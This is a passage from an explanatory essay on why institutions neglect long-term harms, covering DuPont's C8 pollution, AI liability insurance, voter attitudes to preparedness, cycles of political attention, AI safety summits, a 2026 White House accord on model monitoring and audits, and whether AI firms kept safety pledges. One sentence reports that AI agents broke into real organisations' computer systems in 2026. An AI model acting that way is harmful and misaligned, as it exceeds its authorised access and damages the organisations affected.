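In 1984 dollars, Shapira and Zingales estimate the profits from C8 at about $1.1 billion, the damage to health at $369 million and the cost of building and running the incinerator at $18.8 million. Their damage figure is deliberately low, since it covers only six diseases among about 70,000 people and leaves out harm to the environment. Even so, the incinerator would have cost about a twentieth as much as the damage. By these estimates, DuPont could have kept its profits and spared its neighbours most of the harm.

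DuPont eventually paid about $1.1 billion, nearly all of it in 2005 and 2017. Discounted at 9.8%, the return on US Treasury bills in 1984, those payments were worth about $100 million at the time of the meeting. A manager who cared only about profit, and who foresaw the payments exactly, would therefore have bought the incinerator only if she put the chance of being caught above 19%. About two-thirds of the $100 million comes from the 2005 settlements. The 2017 settlement was larger, but it was 33 years away, so discounting cut its value by more than 95%. High interest rates caused much of the reduction. At 4%, the same payments would have been worth about $390 million in 1984, although the present value of the incinerator's running costs would also have been higher.

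Shapira and Zingales think the chance of being caught must have looked smaller than 19%, because the case against DuPont depended on a run of luck:

- The first plaintiffs, a family of farmers, had a personal connection to a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew what to look for in their files.
- One of DuPont's own lawyers had written candid emails about C8 without realising that plaintiffs could obtain them.
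- West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people who had been exposed to a toxin claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
- The plaintiffs' lawyers spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people, which allowed a panel of scientists to link C8 to six diseases.

If each of these four had an independent 50% chance, the chance of all four happening would be about 6%. The overall chance of a large settlement was higher, because other plaintiffs, another state's courts or later research might have exposed DuPont in a different way. It may still have been below 19%, though nobody can now measure it.

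The documents also don't show that anyone at DuPont did this calculation. Company insiders called C8 the "number one legal issue", but the memo of the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard. When DuPont's scientists asked in 1991 for money to study exposure further, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". A firm that avoids learning how bad a harm is can keep treating it as speculative.

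The delay protected individuals too. By 2003, when national newspapers took up the story, 19 of the 29 members of DuPont's 1984 board had died or retired, and the press didn't connect the other ten with C8. Shortly before DuPont lost its first big trial, it moved the business that dealt with C8 into a separate company, Chemours, although the judge made clear that this wouldn't necessarily protect DuPont from the claims.

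Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont partly because it had a reputation for long-term thinking, and theory suggests that such a company is among the least likely to do something like this. One case can't show how often firms behave this way, but it is enough to show that a good reputation and a patient business strategy don't always prevent it.

Larger penalties can deter harm, but they also give a company more reason to hide what it knows, and the judgment-proof problem limits their effect. Shapira and Zingales propose paying rewards to whistleblowers and changing the rules on interest to make delay less profitable. If a court added interest at the firm's own rate of 12% for the fifteen years in the earlier example, the award would grow from $1 billion to about $5.5 billion, and the firm would gain nothing by waiting. A firm with only $400 million would still benefit from the delay, because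 it couldn't pay either amount.

### Insurance for AI developers

Some harms from AI would be discovered much faster than those from C8 were. If an AI system shut down a power grid, the victims would know within hours, and the main obstacle to compensation would probably be the developer's limited assets. Harms that build up slowly, across many people and several companies' models, would be more like DuPont's case, because victims would struggle to show who had caused them.

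Liability insurance could help with both problems by turning the risk of a future disaster into a premium due this year. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss for which it would be fully liable. An insurer that covers the whole loss must charge at least $100 million a year. A safeguard that halves the risk would save the developer about $50 million a year in premiums. Even a manager who has a high hurdle rate and doesn't care what happens in the 2050s would have a reason to pay for the safeguard.

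Insurance also creates moral hazard, because a developer that no longer bears its own losses has less reason to be careful. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can monitor their customers, refuse cover to careless ones and leave part of each loss with the policyholder. Trout expects the largest gains from cover for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, since market pressure already gives a company some reason to avoid selling faulty products. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

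Trout finds several problems in the AI industry, including competition for market share, overconfident founders and too little safety research. Developers do too little of this research because each would bear the cost of its own work while its rivals shared the benefit. An insurer that covered all the leading developers would gain from any research that made their models safer, so it would have more reason to fund that research than any single developer would.

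But an insurer has no reason to charge for harm that its customer will never have to pay for. If courts would make the developer pay in only a quarter of cases, the minimum premium in the example falls from $100 million to $25 million, and the reward for safety falls with it. Insurance can therefore ease the judgment-proof problem if the cover is large enough, but it does not fix weak liability law. This may be one reason Trout thinks insurance works best alongside rules that make developers liable without proof of fault. Insurance also cannot put a useful price on extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

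Insurers can be short-sighted as well. They usually sell liability cover for a year at a time. If a policy covers only claims made during that year, the insurer can ignore a decision today that will lead to claims in fifteen years. When a policy covers everything the developer does during the year, whenever the claims arrive, today's premium has to cover those later claims too. The insurer then has to estimate their cost with little experience, and it must still be solvent when they arrive. It also collects premiums long before it pays claims, which tempts it to charge too little. Trout reviews examples from critics of regulation by insurance, who have found insurers that underpriced risks to win market share and some that encouraged customers to hide information.

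Trout would address this by legally requiring a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own together. With no competitors, the insurer wouldn't need to cut prices to win business. Each developer would also share the cost of the others' disasters, so it would have a reason to want strict standards for all of them. But the insurer would belong to the companies it was supposed to discipline, and they might all prefer low premiums now. Trout would also bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, because the risk would stay with that developer. Trout doesn't expect a suitable insurer to form without intervention, so the proposal depends on legislators willing to impose a cost now to prevent a disaster that may come long after they leave office.

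## Do voters and politicians neglect the future?

A legislator who makes AI developers buy disaster insurance, or raises taxes to build flood defences, faces voters long before most of the benefits arrive. Political scientists have often assumed that voters punish such policies because they care mainly about the present. American voters do seem to give presidents no credit for preparing for disasters. But survey experiments suggest that many people who reject long-term policies do so because they doubt that the government will deliver the promised benefits.

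### Why relief wins votes and preparedness doesn't

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared how Americans vote after federal spending on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers who have lost crops, with how they vote after federal spending on preparedness, such as flood control. They used county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 to relate the vote for the president's party to federal spending in the county over the previous three years. They controlled for disaster damage, the party's previous result, lasting differences between counties and nationwide swings.

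When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Counties that had supported the president's party also received more relief for the same damage, but no more preparedness money.

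Preparedness spending nevertheless saved much more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimate that increasing it by 1% over two election cycles, at a cost of $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so this saved $49.4 million, or about $7.37 for each dollar spent. Flood defences also keep working after that cycle. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness is worth about $15 in total, assuming that the defences lose 6% of their effectiveness a year and discounting future benefits at 4%.

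No ordinary discount rate would justify spending so little. By the same method, a dollar of preparedness is still worth about $7.50 at 12%, the hurdle rate Poterba and Summers found among large American firms. The rate would have to reach about 60% before the dollar was worth less than it cost. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about $1.60 to $13 of damage prevented in a single cycle, but even the low figure implies total benefits of more than three times the cost. The estimate is also an average for projects the government chose to fund, and further projects would probably save less.

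Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, but their tests don't suggest that voters are impatient. If voters had short memories, preparedness spending in the year before an election would win more votes than earlier spending, and it didn't. Voters also ignored projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so the problem wasn't just that a later president got the credit. Larger projects won no more votes than small ones. These tests cover differences of only a few years, so they can't show how voters would treat a benefit decades away.

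The best-supported explanation is that voters reward money they receive themselves. Disaster relief won votes only when the government paid it directly to individuals, not when it went to shared purposes such as clearing debris. Nearly all preparedness spending goes to things a whole community shares. Only 0.4% went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would have rewarded such payments.

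Voters may also know little about preparedness. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) covers a study which found that people opposed the spending because they lacked information about the advantages of preparedness, not because they lacked experience with disasters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that legislators misjudge what the public wants. This is consistent with the election results, since voters can favour flood defences in a poll without knowing which president paid for the local levee.

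One programme suggests that politicians can make preparedness visible enough to win votes. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to work with local businesses and community leaders on preparing for disasters. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra consider this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways.

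### Impatience or doubt?

Election results can't show what voters were thinking, so political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews ran an experiment on Social Security, the American public pension. *Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008) reports the first wave, in which 1,067 adults read a short brief explaining that the system would run short of money. This would force large tax rises and benefit cuts unless the government made smaller ones straight away. The researchers randomly varied whether the trouble would begin in 5, 10 or 40 years.

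On a scale from 0 to 100, support for the reform was about 10 points higher among respondents told that the trouble was 5 years away than among those told it was 40 years away. This is a moderate effect, about as large as the difference a college degree made. It might have been larger if everyone had believed the brief, since the median respondent in the 40-year group later put the trouble only 20 years away.

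A longer wait for the same benefit also means a lower return, so some respondents might have rejected the 40-year version as a bad investment. To check this, Jacobs and Matthews gave other respondents versions in which the benefit grew with the delay, keeping the return at 2.9% a year. The delay mattered just as much. Respondents reacted to the length of the wait but apparently not to the return, so they can't have been applying a discount rate the way an economist would.

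Trust in government made more difference. The researchers asked respondents whether they would be willing to pay for the reform and whether they thought the government wasted a lot of tax money. Among those who thought it did and had heard nothing about the reform's chances of success, willingness to pay was 18 points higher for the 5-year version than for the 40-year one. Among more trusting respondents, the delay had no detectable effect.

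This result could be due to chance, because Jacobs and Matthews tried several measures of trust and only the one about wasted taxes showed this pattern, which was clear only on the question about willingness to pay. But they later surveyed a second group, and the published article, *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), similarly concluded that people discounted delayed benefits largely because they doubted that the policy would work or that politicians would stick to it. It found little evidence of impatience. In *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013), Jacobs and Matthews add that the delay mattered less to respondents who had read that the reform was a "simple matter of bookkeeping".

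The reason voters discount the future matters because institutions can reduce doubts about whether a plan will last. Suppose a perfectly patient voter sees a 5% chance each year that the government will abandon a plan. She gives a benefit 77% of its full weight if it is 5 years away, but only 13% if it is 40 years away. If a better institution cuts the yearly risk to 1%, those weights rise to 95% and 67%, which makes the 5-year plan about a fifth more attractive to her and the 40-year plan about five times as attractive. A voter who discounts at 5% a year purely out of impatience would initially give the 40-year benefit about the same low weight, but a guarantee that the plan will last would not raise it.

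If doubt is the problem, people should be more willing to pay when a body they trust is in charge. Jacobs and Matthews (2015) test this in three experiments in *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods*. The experiments give stronger evidence than the Social Security survey because the researchers assigned the institutions at random, whereas trusting and distrustful people in a survey may differ in many other ways. In one experiment, they proposed raising the petrol tax by a few cents a gallon to repair roads and bridges. Support was a third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would manage the work than when Congress would oversee it. Among conservatives, naming local governments instead of Congress doubled support.

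The other two experiments compared budget rules. People were more willing to pay for investments, from environmental protection to border control, when the money would go into a separate fund that the government could use only for that purpose. Putting unelected, non-partisan officials in charge of the budget did little to reassure them, although the experiments didn't test whether such officials would keep to a long-term goal. In their paper on these experiments, *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (2017), Jacobs and Matthews attribute people's doubts partly to time inconsistency. Voters can see that a later government may have good reasons to spend the money on something else, much as the residents of Kydland and Prescott's flood plain could see that the government would eventually build levees.

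A conjoint experiment in Finland in February 2019 supports only part of this account. Each of 831 respondents made seven choices between pairs of invented policies. The policies' benefits would arrive within two years, in five to ten years, or in twenty to thirty. The policies also varied in other ways, such as subject, cost and the level of government that would decide. Respondents leaned somewhat towards quick and secure benefits, but the researchers didn't find a fundamentally short-sighted public. Distrustful people were no more put off by a delay than trusting ones. This might differ from the American result because Finns tend to trust their government more than Americans do, but the American result on trust may also be less general than it looks.

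How much people care about the future may still matter. Marginal Revolution's *Time Preference, Parenthood and Policy Preferences* (2024) describes a study by Alex Gazmararian, who followed a small sample of couples and found that support for climate policy rose after they had children. People also thought more about the future when he prompted them to think of children. Becoming a parent changes more than a person's time horizon, so the study is weak evidence that impatience affects policy views, but it is a reason not to dismiss the possibility.

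### When politicians invest anyway

How far ahead politicians look depends partly on how long they expect to stay in office. The economists Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi studied this in *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians* (2011). When Argentina returned to democracy in 1983, members of the lower house drew lots for two-year or four-year terms. Those with four-year terms worked harder, by measures such as attendance and the bills they introduced. A lottery in the Senate in 2001 gave a similar result.

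Dal Bó and Rossi found that legislators with longer terms worked harder, although those who soon face re-election might seem to have more reason to impress voters. They think this is because legislative work is partly an investment. A bill can take years to draft and pass, so a member with two years left has less reason to start one. Their evidence is unusually strong because chance decided who got the longer term. But it concerns effort over a few years, and legislators can work hard on policies that do nothing for the 2050s.

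Some governments do impose costs now for benefits decades later. Jacobs notes in *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies* (2016) that democracies vary substantially in their willingness to do so. In his earlier book, *Governing for the Long Term*, he gives three conditions that make such policies likely. Politicians must feel safe enough at the next election to risk angering voters. They must expect the policy's long-term benefits to society to exceed its immediate costs. And they need the institutional capacity to pass it over the objections of organised groups that would bear those costs.

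One of the book's cases is the 1998 reform of the Canada Pension Plan. Officials had forecast that the plan's fund would run out by 2015. The federal government and the provinces agreed to raise contributions from about 6% of covered earnings to 9.9% by 2003, so that workers would build up a reserve instead of leaving a much larger bill to their children. The governing Liberals faced an opposition split between four parties, and they shared the blame for the increase with provincial governments of other parties. The money went to a new investment board at arm's length from ministers, which made the funds harder to divert. Any major change to the plan also needed the consent of two-thirds of the provinces, representing two-thirds of the population.

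That rule could have blocked the reform, but it protected the reform once it had passed. In a country that spreads power widely, long-term policies may be harder to start but easier to keep. Jacobs's conditions are also easier to recognise afterwards than to use for prediction, because a government that has just survived an unpopular decision will look as though it was safe.

### From pensions and levees to AI

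Surveys suggest that people worry more about the immediate harms of AI than about catastrophe. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, who read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Participants were much more concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about it without making them less worried about present harms.

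This ranking doesn't show that people discount the future. Someone may worry less about a catastrophe because she thinks it is unlikely to happen at any time. To separate discounting from doubts about likelihood, researchers would have to describe the same AI disaster to everyone and vary only the date, as Jacobs and Matthews did with pensions.

There is also broad support for safety rules in principle. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. But respondents would not clearly have to give up anything themselves, and the question also covered data security, which protects people now. In the Social Security experiment, the delay put people off most when they had to say whether they would pay, so the Gallup figure probably overstates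 support for a tax to fund AI safety.

A requirement for developers to test their models is different, because the companies would pay first and most voters would never be billed. Jacobs's third condition may matter more than his first for such a rule, because a politician who proposes it has less to fear from voters than from a few well-funded companies with a strong interest in stopping it.

When an AI safeguard works, voters see nothing happen and receive no payment. If they treat safeguards as they treated flood control, a government that prevents an AI disaster will get little credit, while one that compensates the victims may gain votes. Healy and Malhotra could use decades of damage records to estimate what a dollar spent on preparing for natural disasters saves. No such records exist for AI catastrophes, so even a well-informed voter can't check whether money for safeguards is well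 spent. A single large disaster might make AI safety popular, but public attention to a danger often fades long before the work of reducing it is finished.

The pension experiments are a less certain guide. Many participants stood to collect the benefit themselves, and they were judging a simple transfer of money by a programme they already knew. To support an AI safeguard, people have to believe that the danger is real, that the safeguard works and that somebody will keep it in place. They could doubt any of these, so trust might matter even more than it did for pensions. The delay may matter less, because many of the harms people fear from AI could arrive within five years, and voters who expect them that soon have little reason to discount them as distant.

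## How long does political attention to a danger last?

Concern about a danger often rises suddenly after a crisis and fades before anyone has dealt with the danger. American grants for emergency preparedness peaked in 2002, after the anthrax attacks, and had fallen by 31% by 2016. Governments' interest in catastrophic risks from AI rose in 2023, had faded by early 2025 and returned in 2026. The results of a surge of attention depend largely on what people set up before it ends.

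### The issue-attention cycle

The American economist Anthony Downs named this pattern the issue-attention cycle in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). He divided it into five stages:

1. The problem exists, and is often at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. The public discovers the problem, often through a dramatic event. People are frightened, but confident that the country can solve it quickly.
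3. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Drivers dislike smog, for instance, but want to keep their cars.
4. Some people get discouraged, some avoid the subject because it feels threatening, and others get bored. By this time another problem is usually causing alarm.
5. The problem gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals. Programmes created during the surge almost always survive, and often do some good.

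Present bias could also turn voters against a solution when they have to pay for it. But in Downs's account, people learn that the solution costs more than they thought, which may be a sound reason to change their minds.

Downs thought only some problems went through the cycle. These tend to hurt a minority, usually less than 15% of the population. They come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they aren't exciting, or no longer are. People rarely lose interest in the economy, because it affects nearly everyone.

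His example of a programme that survives was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which President Johnson's administration set up to fight poverty. But Congress replaced the office in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981. Head Start, the preschool programme the office launched, still exists.

People can also stop paying attention to a danger while still supporting action against it. Resources for the Future, an environmental research institute, reviewed ten years of polls and found that Americans had largely stopped naming pollution among the country's biggest problems but still supported environmental protection.

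### Does the cycle show up in the data?

Downs relied on his own observations. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his idea on 2,071 changes to American federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Peters and Hogwood counted each time the government created, replaced or abolished a body, because such a change usually takes an explicit decision, whereas a budget can grow through inertia.

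Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. For the environment, 67% of changes came in the 1970s, while natural resources had only 29% in its busiest decade and an earlier peak in the 1930s. The peaks tended to follow public opinion. Peters and Hogwood compared them with 79 Gallup polls that asked people to name the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, public concern and government activity peaked in the same decade, and in another four, government activity peaked a decade later.

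In the areas where comparison was possible, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. This supports Downs's view that a problem keeps more attention than it had at the start, but the comparison is rough. The study's "1930s" cover only seven years and its "1970s" run to mid-1982, which would make later activity look higher. Much of that activity also consisted of replacing bodies the government had set up in a hurry. In commerce, replacements made up 38% of all changes in the 1930s and 76% in the 1940s.

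Peters and Hogwood didn't expect the cycle to describe wars or energy crises, where outside events largely determine how long attention lasts. They also found that a new administration's priorities could start a round of cuts, whatever the public was thinking about.

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave a different account in their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. They tracked decades of press coverage and congressional hearings on subjects such as nuclear power, pesticides and smoking. Policy usually stayed much the same for years because a small group of officials, companies and legislators controlled it. Then attention surged, other committees and agencies got involved, and policy changed quickly before settling down again. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium. In later work on American budgets since 1947, they found that most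 programmes' funding changes little in a typical year, but that huge changes are much more common than they would be if changes followed a bell curve.

On this account, a short surge of attention can have effects that last for decades, because it changes who controls the policy. The effects aren't always protective. For example, enthusiasm for nuclear power in the 1950s left the United States with agencies that both promoted and regulated the industry.

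Thomas Birkland's 1997 book *After Disaster* examines what starts a surge of political attention. He defined a "focusing event" as a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn about at about the same time. Using news coverage and testimony to Congress, he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Disasters had more effect on policy when an organised group was ready to use them. Scientists and engineers pressed for earthquake programmes, and environmental groups used the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 to help break a long deadlock over oil-spill law. Few such groups pressed for hurricane policy, despite the damage hurricanes did. A harm that builds up slowly, as DuPont's C8 pollution did, may never produce a focusing event.

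### Pandemic preparedness

Few dangers have had as many focusing events as epidemics. After the September 2001 terrorist attacks and the anthrax deaths that followed, Congress passed the Bioterrorism Act of 2002 almost unanimously. It then spent billions on stockpiles, hospitals and state health departments, according to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID-19* (Sharfstein and Lurie, 2023). Lurie ran federal preparedness under President Obama.

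Preparedness funding soon began to shrink. HSToday, a homeland-security news site, reports that grants to states and localities fell from $940 million in 2002 to $651 million in 2016, and that funding for a separate hospital programme fell from $515 million in 2004 to $255 million. Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026) reports that the state grants had recovered to $735 million by 2025 and stayed there in 2026. But consumer prices have risen by about 80% since 2002, so the grants now buy less than half as much as they did then. Trust for America's Health, which also produced HSToday's figures, campaigns for larger health budgets.

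The grants shrank despite new scares over SARS in 2003, bird flu in 2005, swine flu in 2009, Ebola in 2014 and Zika in 2015. Emergency money was temporary and came with restrictions, so health departments couldn't easily use it to hire permanent staff or modernise their computers. Congress approved $1.1 billion to fight Zika in 2016, as *Emergence of Arboviruses in the United States* notes, but the government withdrew its funding for a vaccine once the epidemic subsided. The government also failed to replace the more than 85 million N95 masks it gave out during the swine flu pandemic, according to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*.

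International donors spent little even at the peaks. Think Global Health puts aid for pandemic preparedness at $6.5 billion between 1990 and 2021, less than 1% of health aid. The World Bank called this approach "panic and neglect" in 2017, two years before COVID-19 appeared.

Scientists' attention rose and fell in the same way. *How scientific research reacts to international public health emergencies* counted papers on SARS, swine flu, Ebola and Zika, and found that the number published on each disease peaked within two years of the outbreak. Papers on SARS reached 716 in 2004 and then declined for fifteen years. Some decline made sense because the disease had disappeared, but the work already done helped researchers identify a target for COVID-19 vaccines in 2020.

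Earlier surges of attention had left other lasting benefits. In 2006, after the bird flu scare, Congress passed a law that created an agency to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies. Sharfstein and Lurie credit the purchasing powers in that law with allowing the government to back several COVID-19 vaccines at once. But these surges had done little for ordinary public health work, such as testing, tracing contacts and collecting data. An international index ranked the United States as the best-prepared country in the world in October 2019, yet more than a million Americans then died of COVID-19.

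Funding has held up better since that pandemic. The core budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main federal public health agency, stayed between about $6.5 billion and $8 billion from 2011 to 2021. It rose in the next two years and was still $9.2 billion in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). These figures aren't adjusted for inflation, but they look more like Downs's higher plateau than a return to neglect. The plateau may not last, because the Trump administration has proposed $5.5 billion for 2027. The proposal would move some programmes elsewhere and eliminate others.

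### AI safety from Bletchley to New Delhi

AI safety had its own surge of political attention in 2023, after ChatGPT made the technology familiar and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety that November. Later summits had broader aims.

| Summit | Official name | Main declared aims |
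|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Understand the risks of the most capable models and agree how to respond |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Inclusive and sustainable AI, public-interest uses and investment |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Benefits for "people, planet and progress", and wider access to AI |

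At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. At the Paris summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. In New Delhi, one of seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI. Some of this change reflects the choice of hosts, since France wanted investment and India wanted poorer countries to share in the benefits.

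American policy changed more abruptly. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order lasted less than fifteen months, as did the Biden administration's revision of Circular A-4. The Republican Party had promised the revocation in its 2024 platform, so public boredom explains it less well than the political cycles that Peters and Hogwood described, in which a new administration undoes what the last one did.

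Politicians hadn't lost interest in AI itself. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, up 21% from 2023. The count includes mentions of AI's benefits as well as its dangers, so it can't show how attention to risk changed.

### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other concerns?

Some critics of the early summits argued that talk of extinction distracted people from harms that AI was already causing. Downs's account, in which new problems push old ones out of view, gives some reason to expect this. But the headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

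The experiments measured what individuals thought after reading headlines. A person can worry about two things at once, but a parliament has limited time for debates and a newspaper has limited space. The results are therefore good evidence that extinction doesn't crowd out other concerns in people's minds, but they don't show whether it displaces other subjects on the political agenda.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy or policy groups, argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced sustained public mobilisation. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection with their own lives. They find that public concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. This might help keep AI on the agenda, but the laws people then demand may do little to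 prevent a catastrophe.

### The return of attention in 2026

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. Concern grew over the summer after AI agents broke into real organisations' computer systems. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators in AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of development, and global cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to set a pace.

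On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is one page long, and the president described the approach as "self-policing", according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*).

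Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to computer systems, and to have an internal team check that this monitoring worked. An independent auditor would check it too, and a committee of independent directors would receive the reports. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or prescribe a method of testing. The companies are to develop standards together. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wrote that the deal had a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits, so it could gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

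The White House kept up some pressure. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, officials and the companies agreed on 3 December that the companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. The companies would have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and would "aim to" have their board committees review compliance by then. These deadlines make it easier for outsiders to notice a broken promise, but the accord has no legal penalty for missing them. Trump had also announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October and given it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due at the start of February.

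### What outlasts the attention

Several results of the first surge of attention have survived the loss of interest. Only a legislature's vote can repeal the laws on frontier AI in the European Union, California and New York. Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and both have continued under new names. The summit also commissioned an international scientific report on AI risks, whose second full edition came out in February 2026.

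So far, the second surge has left less behind at the federal level. A later president can revoke the June order, as Trump revoked Biden's, and the companies can let the accord lapse without anyone repealing it. The new auditors may prove more durable. Peters and Hogwood note that once a programme exists, its staff and clients have something to lose and will resist changes to it. An auditor that earns fees from the accord has a similar reason to defend it, though it also has a reason to keep its customers happy.

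AI only partly meets Downs's conditions for a problem that fades from view. Known AI incidents have directly harmed only a small share of the public, and the companies that create the risk also provide services that millions of people use. But new models and incidents keep AI in the news, so interest may revive more often than it did for smog or poverty. Pandemic grants, however, shrank even though interest in pandemics revived several times. The accord's supporters also haven't yet had to make all the sacrifices it requires. Its strength will be tested when an auditor objects to a model that has cost billions of dollars and is ready to sell.

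## What has become of AI safety promises so far?

Since 2023, AI developers have promised to test their models, protect them from theft, pay for safety research and hold back any system they can't make safe. They have kept some of these promises and dropped others. OpenAI appears to have broken its promise of computing power for long-term safety research. Anthropic promised to pause but withdrew the promise before it had to act on it. It also built safeguards that its policy required, and in November 2026 it delayed its next model, though its published policy doesn't seem to have required the delay.

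### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. Safety researchers need computing power to run experiments on large models, and they compete for it with colleagues who are training the next product.

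OpenAI didn't explain how it would count the 20%. It could have meant a fifth of its 2023 capacity in each of the four years, or that amount spread over all four, which would be about 5% a year. Even the larger commitment would have become a smaller share of OpenAI's capacity as the company grew. If capacity tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be about 2% of the total by 2025 and less than 1% by 2026.

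The team lasted ten months. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to receiving 20%.

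Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept its pledge, because the pledge didn't include any public accounting. The four years also run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim to have devoted the promised resources to safety research by then. But OpenAI probably broke the promise, judging by the accounts of people who were there and by its decision to disband the team it had created to do the work. This fits present bias, in which a planner commits resources for next year and withdraws them when they are due. But we would see much the same thing if OpenAI's leaders had changed their minds about the research.

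### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed a year later. Among other things, they promised to have outsiders attack their models in search of flaws, to report what the models can and can't do, and to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

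In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, had the six highest scores. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

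These scores measure published evidence, so they may be too low. The companies hadn't promised to publish most of this evidence, and a firm has good reason not to disclose how it guards its weights. Some signatories also do little model development, so the promise hardly applied to them. The scores may be too high in other respects. One indicator measures whether a company advances AI safety research, which a company could satisfy while giving its researchers far less computing power than it had promised. Wang and colleagues also point out that nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments.

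The White House didn't set up any way to monitor the voluntary commitments or report progress to the public. President Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI but not the commitments, perhaps because leaving them in place burdens no one.

### Promises made in Seoul

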